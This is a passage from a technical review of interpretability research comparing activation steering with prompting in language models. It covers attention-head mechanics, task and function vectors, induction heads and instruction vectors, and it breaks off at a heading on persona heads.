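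The paper's counterargument is that replacing the steering vector with a random one of equal length changes the scores even more. This is expected because the replacement lies about 1.4 times as far from the original vector as the sum does. In Qwen, the change from the sum was 0.67 to 0.73 times the change from the replacement, close to the 0.71 that the difference in distance alone would produce. The experiments therefore support the conclusion that many different vectors can receive the same trait score, but they don't establish that those vectors are interchangeable inside the model.

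### How one token can stand in for two

Zhu and Zhu start from the output of a single attention head and work out which change to an existing token would reproduce it. The head compares a query q with the key k_j of each available token and gives that token the weight

a_j = exp(q · k_j / √d_k)

where d_k is the number of dimensions in a key. The head's output is the average of the tokens' values v_j, weighted by a_j. Three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, compute the query, keys and values from the residual stream. Adding a prompt token p gives the head one more key and value to include. Steering instead adds a displacement r to the state of the last input token t, which changes the key and value of that token.

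The two outputs are equal if the steered token replaces t and p together. This requires a single displacement that changes the token's weight to a_t + a_p and its value to the weighted average of the two original values. Such a displacement exists if some direction z changes the token's weight without changing its value, meaning that q · W_K z ≠ 0 and W_V z = 0. This direction affects the QK circuit but does not affect the OV circuit. Under this condition, Zhu and Zhu's theorem guarantees a displacement that makes the outputs exactly equal.

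Heads in real models probably meet the condition easily. A head's value typically has about a hundred dimensions and the residual stream has thousands, so W_V discards most directions. The condition holds if any discarded direction affects the token's weight.

A head with two-dimensional token states is enough to see the construction at work. Let the first number in each state be the token's value and the second its key, and let q = 1 and d_k = 1:

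| Token | Key | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier token | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Last input token t | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Prompt token p | ln 2 | 2 | 8 |
| t after steering | ln 3 | 3 | 6 |

Without the prompt token, the output is (0 + 2)/2 = 1. With it, the output is (1×0 + 1×2 + 2×8)/4 = 4.5. Together, t and p have a weight of 3 and an average value of (1×2 + 2×8)/3 = 6. The steered token therefore has to move from (2, 0) to (6, ln 3), so the displacement is r = (4, ln 3) ≈ (4, 1.10). The head then computes (1×0 + 3×6)/4 = 4.5, the same as with the prompt.

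Zhu and Zhu's general formula builds r from two parts. The first moves t a fraction a_p/(a_t + a_p) of the way towards p. Here the fraction is two thirds, so the move is two thirds of (6, ln 2), or (4, 0.46). This gives the right value but too little weight, so the second part adds enough of z, here (0, 0.64), to make up the missing weight.

The example also resolves the apparent contradiction with Mishra and colleagues' theorem. There may be no text that gives a token a value of 6 and a key of ln 3, so the steered state can lie in one of their holes, but the head still outputs 4.5 in both runs.

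### Later tokens and longer prompts

The displacement was computed for one query, but each token the model generates has its own query. If q changes to 2 in the example, the weights of t and p become 1 and 4, and the prompted output is 34/6, or 5.67. The steered token now has a weight of 9, which gives an output of 54/10, or 5.40, so the two outputs match only approximately.

Zhu and Zhu's transfer lemma shows that the match survives a change of query if the change is perpendicular to both k_p − k_t and W_K r. Such a change preserves both the ratio between the weights of p and t and the factor by which steering multiplies the weight of t. In a head with 128-dimensional queries, the query can change freely in at least 126 dimensions, whereas the query in the one-dimensional example can't change freely at all.

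For any other query, the error grows at most in proportion to ρ, the distance from the nearest query for which the lemma guarantees a match:

error ≤ D (2‖k_p − k_t‖ + ‖W_K r‖) ρ / (4√d_k)

D is the largest distance between any two of the original values, and the error can never exceed D. For the change from q = 1 to q = 2, the formula gives a limit of about 5, but the actual error is 0.27. The formula guarantees that small changes in the query cause small errors, but it may greatly overstate the error for a given query.

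A longer prompt is harder to match because its tokens have different keys. A new query can shift the head's attention from one prompt token to another, changing the mixture of values it receives. A single steered token supplies only one value, so it cannot reproduce this change. In the lemma, each additional prompt token can add another direction in which the query must not change. With 50 prompt tokens whose keys are all independent, a 128-dimensional query keeps 77 or 78 free dimensions, and with 128 such tokens it has none. This fits the behavioural result for public figures, where a prompt naming Marie Curie worked much better than a vector. Steering more tokens doesn't solve the problem, because they all receive the same displacement and their different keys add further restrictions.

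The proofs leave out normalisation and the encoding of token positions, both of which affect real attention heads, so Zhu and Zhu tested the predictions in the attention layers of OLMo 3 7B, using 100 examples. The number of free dimensions fell as they added prompt tokens or steered tokens. They also fitted a vector to imitate four prompt tokens and then changed the query. The error was very small when the query stayed within the predicted free directions, and grew as the query moved away from them. Longer prompts and more steered tokens tended to produce larger errors. The geometry thus seems to hold approximately in a real model, although they measured attention outputs at a given layer and not the finished text.

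### Steering only at the start

A prompt affects a response through tokens that later tokens can attend to, and the theorem shows that a steered token can act in the same way. Zhu and Zhu therefore asked whether steering has to continue throughout a response. Their method, Prefix Steering, adds an ordinary difference-in-means vector at the last prompt token, or at that token and the next few, and then stops. They tested it on Qwen3 1.7B and 14B and OLMo 3 7B and 32B, with five tasks: refusing harmful requests, positive sentiment, politeness, and two formats for the final answer to a mathematics problem. They also measured accuracy on general knowledge or mathematics questions to see whether steering reduced it.

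Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the control of continuous steering with less loss of accuracy, though continuous steering was stronger in some cases. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxing the final answer, while steering did better on refusal and on giving the answer in plain text. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models tend to box mathematical answers and that this tendency is harder to override by prompting than by steering.

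A brief intervention can be made stronger to compensate for its length. If λ is the strength used at many positions, the corresponding strength at a single position j is

β* = λ × (total attention weight of all steered positions) / (attention weight of position j)

For a token that receives a quarter of the attention given to the steered positions, β* is 4λ. This strength matches the attention output exactly only if steering leaves the attention weights unchanged. In a comparison with steering at 128 positions in OLMo 3 7B, β* gave the smallest average error of the strengths tested. It may not be the best strength for controlling behaviour, because a closer match to continuous steering may also reproduce its loss of accuracy.

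The answer-format tasks best show how long the influence lasts, because the model writes out its reasoning before the final answer. The vector's effect evidently lasts through the reasoning, but the generated text could be what sustains it. In Li and colleagues' coin-toss experiment, where the researchers supplied all the later text, the effect of a one-off vector mostly faded in Llama-3.1-8B after new tosses. Teacher forcing the same reasoning in both runs would show whether the altered activations alone can determine the answer's format.

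### From one head to the whole model

The exact match may not extend even to the other heads in the same layer, because they all receive the same displacement and each may need a different one. Zhu and Zhu construct a layer with two heads that can each be matched separately but not together. The prompt gives both heads an output of −0.42. To make their outputs equal, a displacement must change both coordinates of the token's state equally, and no such displacement brings the outputs below −0.37. In other layers, the combined output can match even though the individual heads' outputs differ, because their errors cancel.

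A standard steering vector is even more restricted because experimenters reuse it for many inputs, while Zhu and Zhu's displacement depends on the prompt, context and query. In OLMo 3 7B, they computed a displacement that matched the combined heads as closely as possible and compared it with the difference-in-means vector for refusal. The two had positive cosine similarity at every layer tested. Zhu and Zhu describe them as "highly correlated" in the main text but only as partially aligned in the appendix, where they point out that the difference-in-means vector need not satisfy the matching conditions.

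The theorem assumes that the query and all other token states are the same in both runs. Once the runs differ anywhere, the next layer receives different inputs, so the assumption no longer holds there. One could look for a separate displacement at each layer, but Zhu and Zhu don't prove that a suitable set exists.

The proofs show that a steered token can be exactly equivalent to a prompt token at one head, for one query and a limited family of others. The internal states cannot be completely equal, but they can agree in everything that affects the answer. Nobody has proved that such agreement extends through a whole model. Where the vector is added also matters. In Zhu and Zhu's construction, the vector changes a token that the head then reads, so steering depends on that head just as a prompt does, unlike a vector added directly at the answer position.

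## Attention heads that build task vectors, and what injecting one skips

In 2023, Hendel and colleagues, working on task vectors, and Todd and colleagues, working on function vectors, independently showed that a model can perform a task with no examples in its prompt if a vector computed from examples is injected into its activations. The attention heads that normally read the examples then have nothing to read. The drop in performance compared with a prompt that includes examples indicates how much the examples contribute beyond the vector.

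A task vector might contain the answer to one query as well as the task. To avoid this, Hendel and colleagues ended the example prompt with a dummy query. For a task about the colours of foods, they saved the state at the arrow in "Plum →" and inserted it at the arrow in "Corn →". They also tried blocking attention to the query, but this worked poorly. Across 18 tasks with one-token answers and seven models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, the dummy-query method kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy of full prompts. With neither examples nor a task vector, the models were right only 10% to 20% of the time. When the researchers decoded LLaMA 13B's French-to-English vector into words, the top twenty included "English" and "translate", although the prompt contained neither.

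### How to build a function vector

Todd and colleagues first tried adding the average state from prompted runs to a bare query. At layer 12 of GPT-J, this produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. They got a stronger vector by finding the attention heads that carry the task. For antonyms, the procedure works as follows:

1. Run the model on 100 prompts, each with ten correct pairs such as "hot" and "cold" and then a query such as "dark". For each head, average its output at the last token. The average, ā, mostly loses the particular words and keeps what antonym prompts have in common.
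2. Make 25 more prompts and shuffle the answers, so that "hot" might go with "small". The model is now less likely to give the right answer.
3. Run each shuffled prompt p̃ again with one head's output a replaced by its average ā, and measure the change in the probability of the correct answer y. This is the head's causal indirect effect:

   CIE = P(y | p̃, with a set to ā) − P(y | p̃)

4. Average the effect over all prompts and tasks, and keep the heads with the highest scores. In GPT-J, these were 10 of 448 heads, ranked on 18 tasks.
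5. Add up the antonym averages of the chosen heads. The sum is the function vector.
6. Give the model a new query without examples, and add the vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers.

If replacing a head's output raises the probability of "light" from 10% to 15%, its effect on that prompt is 0.05. The highest average effect of any head in GPT-J was about 0.053, so no single head was responsible for the task. The chosen heads are the same for every task, and only their average outputs differ. These heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples, so they are reading heads in the sense used here. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extends the search from examples to other prompts, including instructions.

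With the antonym vector injected, GPT-J correctly answered 48.2% of the queries without examples that it could answer when given ten. The vector also raised the share of completions containing an antonym from 1.5% to 55.2% for the unfinished sentence 'The word "x", means'.

One function vector turns "big" into "small" and "small" into "big". Todd and colleagues point out that a fixed offset between words could not do this, because adding it twice would have to return the original word, which is possible only if the offset is zero. Another function vector makes GPT-J continue "Sunday" with "Monday" and "December" with "January". The later layers must therefore apply some operation to the query, as the late-joining hypothesis requires.

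Injecting the vector also changes the layer at which task information arrives. Two of the ten GPT-J heads are in layers 12 and 24, but the experimenters add the sum of all ten heads' average outputs at layer 9. When they instead added each head's average output at its own layer, performance was about the same on most of the six tasks they tested. Layer-by-layer comparisons of prompted and steered runs should account for this difference.

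When a task vector replaces the examples in a prompt, the model can no longer copy words from them, learn from them which answers are possible, match the query to the most similar ones, or attend to them again in later layers. The vector may already contain the results of some of these steps.

### Copying from the examples

An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In a sequence such as "A B … A", it attends to B and raises B's score as the next token. Many researchers regarded induction heads as the main mechanism of learning from examples because they copy patterns from the prompt.

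In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To score induction, they repeated a sequence of 50 random tokens and measured how much attention each head gave to the token that followed the current one in the first copy. They scored function-vector heads by their causal indirect effect. The top 2% of heads on each score did not overlap at all in seven models, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. But the two scores were correlated, and function-vector heads were typically around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

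This correlation can make induction heads look more important than they are. Yin and Steinhardt tested their importance on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt, disabling between 1% and 20% of all heads by fixing their outputs at an average value. Disabling the heads with the highest induction scores reduced accuracy more than disabling random heads. But when they spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, disabling induction heads did about as little damage as disabling random ones in models above 1 billion parameters. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

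On these tasks, a steered run probably loses little by skipping pure copying. In many of them, such as finding the antonym of a new word, the answer doesn't appear in the examples. Skipping copying could matter more on tasks that require repeating an invented word from the prompt. Induction heads mattered more for another measure, how much better the model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Earlier studies used this measure, and Yin and Steinhardt consider that the main reason for the disagreement.

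In the Pythia models, many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, while no heads changed in the other direction. Strong induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and strong function-vector heads after about 16,000. In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues found that three of their ten function-vector heads still had high induction scores.

### Learning which answers are possible

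In a classification task, a model has to learn the possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative", and decide which one fits the query. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) attribute these two functions to different attention heads. Their method uses the decoder, which has one vector for each word. The more a head's output points along a word's vector, the more it directly raises that word's score.

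The recognition score of a head is the length of the part of its output a that lies in the space spanned by the label vectors:

R = ‖proj(a)‖

Its learning score measures how far that part favours the correct label y* over the wrong labels y′:

L = average over y′ of a · (w_y* − w_y′) / R

Suppose two labels, "positive" and "negative", have perpendicular decoder vectors of length 1, and "positive" is correct. A head that adds 3 to both scores has R = 4.24 and L = 0, because it promotes both labels equally. A head that adds 1 to "positive" and subtracts 1 from "negative" has R = 1.41 and L = 1.41.

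In Llama3-8B, the researchers disabled the top 3% of each kind while the model worked on seven classification datasets with eight examples per prompt:

| Heads disabled | Share of answers that were valid labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Task-recognition heads | Fell from nearly 100% to about 20% | Fell drastically |
| Task-learning heads | Fell by about 10% | Fell by about 30% |

Changing the examples gave further evidence that the two kinds of head do different jobs. When the researchers scrambled the letters of the example texts, so that nothing linked a text to its label, disabling the learning heads had little effect on performance, but disabling the recognition heads still greatly reduced it. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary ones such as "0" and "1", disabling the recognition heads had little effect. A vector from the recognition heads may therefore be tied to the original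 labels and fail to convey new ones.

Yang and colleagues also built a vector from each kind of head and added it to queries without examples. The recognition vector raised classification accuracy to about the level of full prompts, while the learning vector helped less. So a vector can supply the set of possible answers even though the steered run never processes the examples that define that set. The learning heads attend mostly to the query, which is also present in a steered run, so they may still choose the answer after injection. Only tracing circuits in steered runs could confirm this.

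Part of the effect could also come from directly raising the scores of all the labels, since recognition heads are by definition those that write label words into the residual stream. That may be enough if the model already scores the correct label highest. But the sentiment vector that Todd and colleagues took from GPT-J had little effect on bare queries, even though it decodes to "positive" and "negative".

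The recognition vector's advantage also depends on having a fixed list of answers. When Yang and colleagues asked for short positive or negative film reviews, a language model that graded sentiment and coherence rated the reviews produced with the learning vector highest.

Yang and colleagues' results for induction heads seem to contradict those of Yin and Steinhardt, since disabling the top 3% of induction heads caused large losses, much like disabling recognition heads. But they did not spare the heads that score highly on both measures, and induction heads overlapped strongly with recognition heads. Yang and colleagues cite Yin and Steinhardt as observing a strong overlap between induction and function-vector heads, but Yin and Steinhardt found correlated scores and little or no overlap. The tasks also differ. In classification, the correct label usually appears in the prompt, so heads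 that copy words from the examples can help establish the set of labels.

Shuffled prompts show that examples supply more than the vector does. Todd and colleagues added function vectors for six tasks to two kinds of prompt, again counting only queries that the model could answer with ten correct examples:

| Model | Bare query | With vector | Shuffled examples | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
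| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

Shuffled examples pair inputs with the wrong answers, but they still show the format and the kind of answer required. With these in the prompt, GPT-J recovered most of the accuracy it lacked with the vector alone. Some of this gain may come from the model's ability to sometimes guess the task even from shuffled pairs.

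### Matching the query to the examples

If a model answered by finding the examples most similar to the query, a fixed vector would be a poor substitute, because different queries would need different examples. Many theoretical studies describe in-context learning in this way. In a simplified attention layer, the prediction for a query x is

ŷ = η Σ y_i (x_i · x)

where x_i and y_i are the input and answer of example i, and η is a constant. The more similar an example's input is to the query, the more its answer counts.

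Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, tested how individual examples contribute to a function vector, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. They let the last token attend to only one example and the query, recorded the resulting vector v_i, and repeated this for every example. They then tried to rebuild the vector v of the full prompt as a weighted sum:

v ≈ w_1v_1 + w_2v_2 + … + w_nv_n

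The weights depended on an example's position but were the same across a batch of prompts with different queries. Even so, the rebuilt vectors had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 to the originals and explained at least 87.5% of their variance. Injecting the rebuilt vectors into bare queries also recovered most of the original vectors' accuracy. Some similarity is automatic because each v_i includes whatever the heads read from the query, but a comparison with a null model indicated that the additive pattern was not trivial.

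How much attention function-vector heads gave an example depended largely on its position and on how clearly it identified the task. On ordinary tasks, the heads favoured later examples. To separate clarity from position, Wang and colleagues included ambiguous examples, such as "put → put" in a past-tense task, which would fit both forming the past tense and copying the word. Some prompts had ten examples, of which three were unambiguous. When the examples could not attend to one another, those three received 32% of the heads' attention to the examples. When they could, the share rose to 61%.

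In most ambiguous tasks, the query had little influence on which examples the heads preferred. Replacing the query mainly changed the total attention to the examples, while replacing the examples changed how the heads distributed that attention. Capitalisation tasks were an exception because the query itself helped to identify the task. On ordinary tasks, the importance of the query varied. Injecting a fixed vector therefore loses less than the similarity theory would predict, but it may still lose something.

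What a steered run does skip is the comparison among examples that determines their weights. Wang and colleagues examined whether this comparison affects where the heads look or what they copy. They recorded queries, keys and values from runs in which examples could attend to one another and from runs in which they could not, and combined them in all four possible ways. If F(QK, V) is the accuracy of the resulting function vector, with 1 for activations from runs that allowed comparison and 0 for the others, the contribution of queries and keys is

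φ_QK = ½[F(1,0) − F(0,0)] + ½[F(1,1) − F(0,1)]

φ_QK is the gain from changing the queries and keys, averaged over making that change before and after changing the values. Across Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, φ_QK was usually larger and more consistently positive than the contribution of the values. Comparing examples therefore mainly improves where the heads attend. The function vector contains the result of this selection, so a steered run can use that result without repeating the selection.

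### Returning to the examples in later layers

In an ordinary prompted run, later layers can still attend to the examples. Hendel and colleagues concluded that these layers make little use of them, because when they injected a vector for one task into a prompt with examples of another, the model mostly performed the injected task. But this result only covers conflicting tasks, and later layers might still use examples that agree with the vector.

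An experiment by Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, suggests that they do. The researchers injected a task vector into Llama-13B and varied the number of correct examples in the prompt:

| Task category | Vector, no examples | Vector, four examples | Four examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 68.8% | 88.7% | 84.8% |
| Algorithmic | 86.2% | 89.5% | 88.1% |
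| Translation | 73.5% | 86.3% | 83.3% |
| Linguistic | 85.2% | 92.8% | 88.9% |
| Two-way mappings | 50.7% | 70.4% | 67.2% |

The vector replaces the state of the final arrow, erasing whatever earlier layers had gathered there from the four examples. After that, the examples can help only through the arrow's attention in later layers, either to the examples themselves or to the query word, whose state they have also influenced. A single injection evidently leaves out something useful, since accuracy rose in every category, and by about 20 points for knowledge and two-way mappings.

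### A single blended example

Dong and colleagues propose that an injected task vector works like one example made by blending all the original ones. They derive this from a simplified transformer without the softmax function in its attention layers. Each task is an unknown matrix W that turns an input x into an answer y = Wx. From n examples, an attention layer can in effect estimate the matrix as

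W′ ∝ y_1x_1ᵀ + y_2x_2ᵀ + … + y_nx_nᵀ

For models trained on prompts with a separate arrow token, they identify near-optimal solutions in which the arrow's state holds a weighted blend of the examples, with input x̄ = Σβ_ix_i and answer ȳ = Σβ_iy_i. If this blend replaces the examples, the estimate becomes

W′ ∝ ȳx̄ᵀ

This matrix has rank one, which means that it turns every input into a multiple of the same answer ȳ.

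Suppose a task swaps two items, with examples (1, 0) → (0, 1) and (0, 1) → (1, 0). Adding the two examples' matrices gives a matrix that swaps the items correctly. If the examples are instead blended in equal parts first, they become (1, 1) → (1, 1), and the resulting matrix turns (1, 0) into (1, 1), an equal mixture of both items.

More generally, Dong and colleagues prove that a rank-one matrix can turn x into y and y back into x only if y = x or y = −x. Every output of such a matrix lies on one line, so x and y both lie on it. The matrix multiplies every vector on that line by the same number λ. Hence y = λx and x = λy, so λ² = 1 and λ is either 1 or −1.

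They tested this limit in Llama-7B with prompts that mixed a mapping with its inverse, such as changing lower-case letters to upper case and upper-case letters to lower case:

| Mapping | Prompt, one direction | Vector, one direction | Prompt, both directions | Vector, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 100% | 91% | 100% | 55% |
| English and Spanish | 92% | 88% | 64% | 43% |
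| Present tense and gerund | 99% | 95% | 80% | 41% |
| Present and past tense | 98% | 91% | 52% | 33% |
| Singular and plural | 88% | 78% | 76% | 51% |

The case-changing result is the clearest because the full prompt solved the task perfectly. With the vector, the model usually chose the right letter but could not determine which case to use. In some other tasks, mixing the directions also made the full prompt much less accurate, so the vector does not explain the whole decline. Two exceptions fit the theorem. On copying letters, where y = x, the vector reached 98%, compared with 100% for the full prompt. On antonyms, which the researchers liken to y = −x, it reached 73%, compared with 83%.

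However, the rank-one limit can't apply literally to a large language model. Task vectors work well for capitals, but a rank-one matrix turns every country into a multiple of the same output, so it could not give Paris for France and Warsaw for Poland. The model must already store the individual facts, and the vector may only need to select the operation "name the capital". If so, another possible reason for the failures on two-way tasks is that a vector from mixed examples selects two stored operations at once, without specifying which one applies to each input. Copying and finding antonyms are single operations, so they would not have this problem.

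In small transformers that Dong and colleagues trained on regression problems, an injected vector did about as well as one ordinary example. But in Llama-13B, injecting a vector into a query with no examples averaged 72.3% across the five task categories, close to the 72.9% for two ordinary examples without a vector. A vector that blends ten examples can therefore be more useful than a typical single example, even if it occupies only one position.

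### Accuracy with full prompts and with injection

*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) treats a task vector as successfully formed only if injecting it brings accuracy close to that of the full prompt and above that of a bare query. By this standard, success varies greatly by task and model. The figures below include queries that the model answered wrongly even with the full prompt:

| Source | Model | Task | Full prompt | Injection |
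|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendel and colleagues | LLaMA 13B | Next letter of the alphabet | 94% | 100% |
| Hendel and colleagues | LLaMA 13B | Antonym | 80% | 74% |
| Hendel and colleagues | LLaMA 13B | Last item in a list | 92% | 70% |
| Hendel and colleagues | GPT-J | Upper to lower case | 100% | 46% |
| Hendel and colleagues | Pythia 2.8B | English to Spanish | 76% | 26% |
| Todd and colleagues | GPT-J | Past tense of the last verb in a list | 89% | 18% |
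| Todd and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | Past tense of the last verb in a list | 98% | 93% |
| Todd and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | Capital of the last country in a list | 81% | 91% |
| Todd and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | French for the last word in a list | 84% | 13% |

The two groups' figures are not directly comparable, because a task vector overwrites the existing state while a function vector adds to it. Equal accuracy also does not establish that injection recreates the state of a prompted run. Researchers need to swap activations between the runs to establish this.

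Injection can beat the full prompt when the model has trouble working out the task from examples. Todd and colleagues built a vector for "capital of the last country" by arithmetic:

last capital = last item + first capital − first item

In GPT-J, the combined vector reached 60%, compared with 32% for a prompt with ten examples of the task and 15% for the vector taken from those examples. The model could evidently perform the operation more often than it did when prompted. But combining vectors did not work reliably. In Llama 2 13B, the combined vector reached 37%, compared with 86% for the prompt.

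A vector can select the right task even when its accuracy is low. With the English-to-French vector, GPT-J mistranslated "wolf", but the token whose log-probability rose most was "lou", the beginning of the correct answer, "loup". For "advertisement", the vector promoted the beginnings of both "publicité" and "annonce", although the test accepted only "publicité".

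## Which components instructions and persona prompts use

Function-vector heads process worked examples, but chat models mostly receive other kinds of prompt, such as instructions and persona descriptions. If a model processes these with different heads, a steering vector could share components with one prompt but not with another written to produce the same behavior. Anyone claiming that steering uses "the same circuit as the prompt" would then need to specify the kind of prompt.

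### Different heads for instructions and examples

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson and colleagues built function vectors from instructions such as "Map country names to their capitals". They had Llama-3.1-405B, a much larger model than the ones they tested, write instructions for 50 datasets, and kept the instructions that worked best. They scored heads by comparing informative prompts with uninformative ones, as Todd and colleagues had done with examples, and built each vector from the 20 highest-scoring heads.

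Shuffling the answers makes a set of examples uninformative, but an instruction has no answers to shuffle. Davidson and colleagues therefore tried three kinds of replacement text, each about as long as the real instruction and about as probable according to the model. For the antonym instruction "Create an opposing term", the replacements included:

| Replacement | Example |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | "Success bearings line example" |
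| Text from Wikipedia | "The adult cattle egret" |
| Instruction for another task | "Provide the plural version" |

An instruction for another task still indicates that there is a task to do, so comparing it with the real instruction isolates information about which task it is. Random tokens and Wikipedia text don't indicate any task, so comparisons with them also capture information about whether there is one. The choice of comparison text had little effect on which heads scored highest, and the researchers averaged the scores.

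Instructions and examples raise accuracy by about the same amount, but most of the strongest attention heads matter mainly for one or the other. Across the datasets, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right 84.6% of the time with ten examples, 85.1% with instructions and 7.7% with neither. The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples had only four heads in common, both in this model and in its base version, which was not trained to follow instructions. In the two Llama-3.2-3B models, they had seven in common. Two random sets of 20 heads would share less than one on average, so the overlap is larger than chance would predict.

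The cut-off at 20 may exaggerate the separation. In these four models, the top heads for examples had on average 2.2 to 4.8 times the causal effect of the top heads for instructions, which suggests that more heads contribute to processing an instruction. When many heads each contribute a little, small differences in score determine which ones fall within the cut-off. Davidson and colleagues also acknowledge that their method could have missed a common representation.

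The shared heads tend to be in later layers, and their outputs under the two kinds of prompt become more similar with depth. This is consistent with a shared execution stage, but similarity near the output is weak evidence for one.

These results complicate the test of disabling the heads that read examples. If steering still works without those heads, it does not necessarily use a different pathway from prompting, because many instructions might still work too. A fairer comparison would include several kinds of prompt and test whether the steered run differs from them more than they differ from one another.

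### Crossed heads and combined vectors

To build a function vector, researchers choose attention heads and average their outputs over a set of prompts. Davidson and colleagues tried choosing heads with instructions and averaging their outputs over prompts with examples, and also tried the reverse. Both combinations did worse than using the same type of prompt for both steps, though the first did better than the second in most comparisons. Vectors from unrelated heads, or from the heads with the lowest scores, did no better than adding no vector.

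The causal effects of the heads show a similar asymmetry. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as changes in the probability of the correct answer:

| Heads chosen with | Effect in the example setting | Effect in the instruction setting |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 0.0147 | 0.0019 |
| Instructions | 0.0037 | 0.0067 |

Instruction heads help more with examples (0.0037) than example heads help with instructions (0.0019). Davidson and colleagues infer that reading instructions relies on heads that play a minor role in reading examples, and that learning from examples is the more basic ability.

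However, the strongest heads already have larger effects in the example setting. As a share of the effect achieved by the best heads for each setting, instruction heads reach 25% with examples, and example heads reach 28% with instructions. In the other three models the figures are 16% to 23% and 33% to 50%, so the asymmetry reverses. The researchers point out that the median head has a larger effect in the instruction setting, but it has almost no effect in either setting, so this is little evidence about the strongest heads. The result for crossed vectors does not depend on this calculation, but it could also arise if examples produce a stronger task signal in most heads.

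Adding an instruction vector and an example vector together usually worked better than adding either alone. The exception was the base Llama-3.1-8B model, for which the chosen layer suited instruction vectors poorly. The gain could come from the two vectors carrying different information, or only from the combined vector being longer. In some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well as adding both, so part of the gain comes from length alone. Doubling a vector was less competitive at each model's best layer, or when the vector was tested on the kind of prompt it did not come from. This suggests that some of the gain probably comes from different information.

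Instruction vectors from instruction-tuned models also substantially raised accuracy in three base models, almost to the level of the tuned models, but they had little effect in the Llama 3.2 family. The later layers of those three base models could evidently carry out the tasks once they received a suitable vector. Instruction tuning seems to have mainly improved how models turn the text of an instruction into that vector, which is the step that steering skips.

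### Where the model represents an instruction

Function vectors capture what reaches the last token of a prompt. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) looked for a summary earlier in the prompt, at the punctuation mark that ends the instruction. They used the 1- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models and pairs of tasks with identical queries. For example, the query in one pair was the name of an animal, and one instruction was to give its typical colour while the other was to say whether it can fly.

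Bigoulaeva and colleagues saved the residual stream at the punctuation mark and ran the model again on a meaningless filler token followed by the query. In this second run, they replaced the filler's state at one or two layers with the saved state, which they call an instruction vector. They measured the change in the reciprocal rank of the correct answer (1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on). The saved states often improved the rank, so the model had condensed at least part of the instruction before it reached the query.

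An instruction vector of this kind sits at the filler token, and later tokens have to attend to it, much as in Zhu and Zhu's construction. It therefore still depends on the reading heads. A function vector also stands in for an instruction, but it enters at the last token, after the reading is complete.

Patching two layers together sometimes achieved far more than patching each alone. In the base 1B model, on the question of whether an animal can fly, layers 4 and 8 together raised the reciprocal rank by 0.17, while neither layer alone raised it by more than about 0.05. Bigoulaeva and colleagues call such effects superadditive, meaning that for layers i and j

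effect(i and j) ≥ effect(i) + effect(j)

They conclude that the layers interact non-linearly, even though a linear classifier could identify the task from these states with over 98% accuracy. A model can thus represent its task linearly and still use that information non-linearly.

The evidence that this is a general rule is weaker. On animal colours, the base 1B model gained 0.14 from patching layers 6 and 7 together, less than the sum of the gains from patching them separately (0.11 and 0.10). The inequality also counts ties, so two patches that change nothing satisfy it. Reciprocal rank can also create superadditivity by itself. Suppose two patches each raise the correct answer's raw score by the same amount, and either one alone moves it from tenth place to fourth, a gain of 0.15 in reciprocal rank. If both together move it to first place, the gain is 0.9, even though their effects on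 the raw score are additive.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues report the same pattern for raw scores in the 7B models, again with exceptions. In one of them, patching layers 0 and 1 together raised the raw score for the question about flying by 4.41, while patching them separately raised it by 4.05 and 3.44.

Where the interaction is real, it probably arises because later tokens attend to the end of the instruction in several layers and use different information from it in each. After a patch at layer 4, the filler's state develops without access to the rest of the instruction, so by layer 8 it may no longer contain the information the heads there use, which a second patch would supply.

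A single steering vector added at the end of an instruction could fail for the same reason. Its failure would not prove that the direction is irrelevant, because the direction might work only together with a change in another layer. This is probably less of a problem for a vector added at the answer position, which can already contain what heads gathered in several layers. Bigoulaeva and colleagues did not test either prediction, because they replaced whole states instead of adding steering vectors.

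They also traced the flow of information from the end of the instruction to the answer in the 1B models. Starting from each token, they followed the strongest attention links through the layers and kept the paths that placed the correct answer among the top 100 tokens. Across instructions, the heads on these paths were nearly the same in the earliest layers but differed in later ones. The researchers therefore describe instruction vectors as "circuit selectors", which the model builds in much the same way for every task and which determine which later components process the query.

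If so, a vector that imitated the state at the end of an instruction should also activate the later heads that the instruction uses. The tracing does not establish this, because it follows attention without intervening, and a head can lie on a path without being necessary. However, one detail supports the idea of an early summary. The instruction about flying had a second sentence, "Print 'yes' or 'no'". The main request was already complete at the full stop before that sentence, and more of the successful paths started there than from any other token the researchers examined.

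### The heads behind a persona

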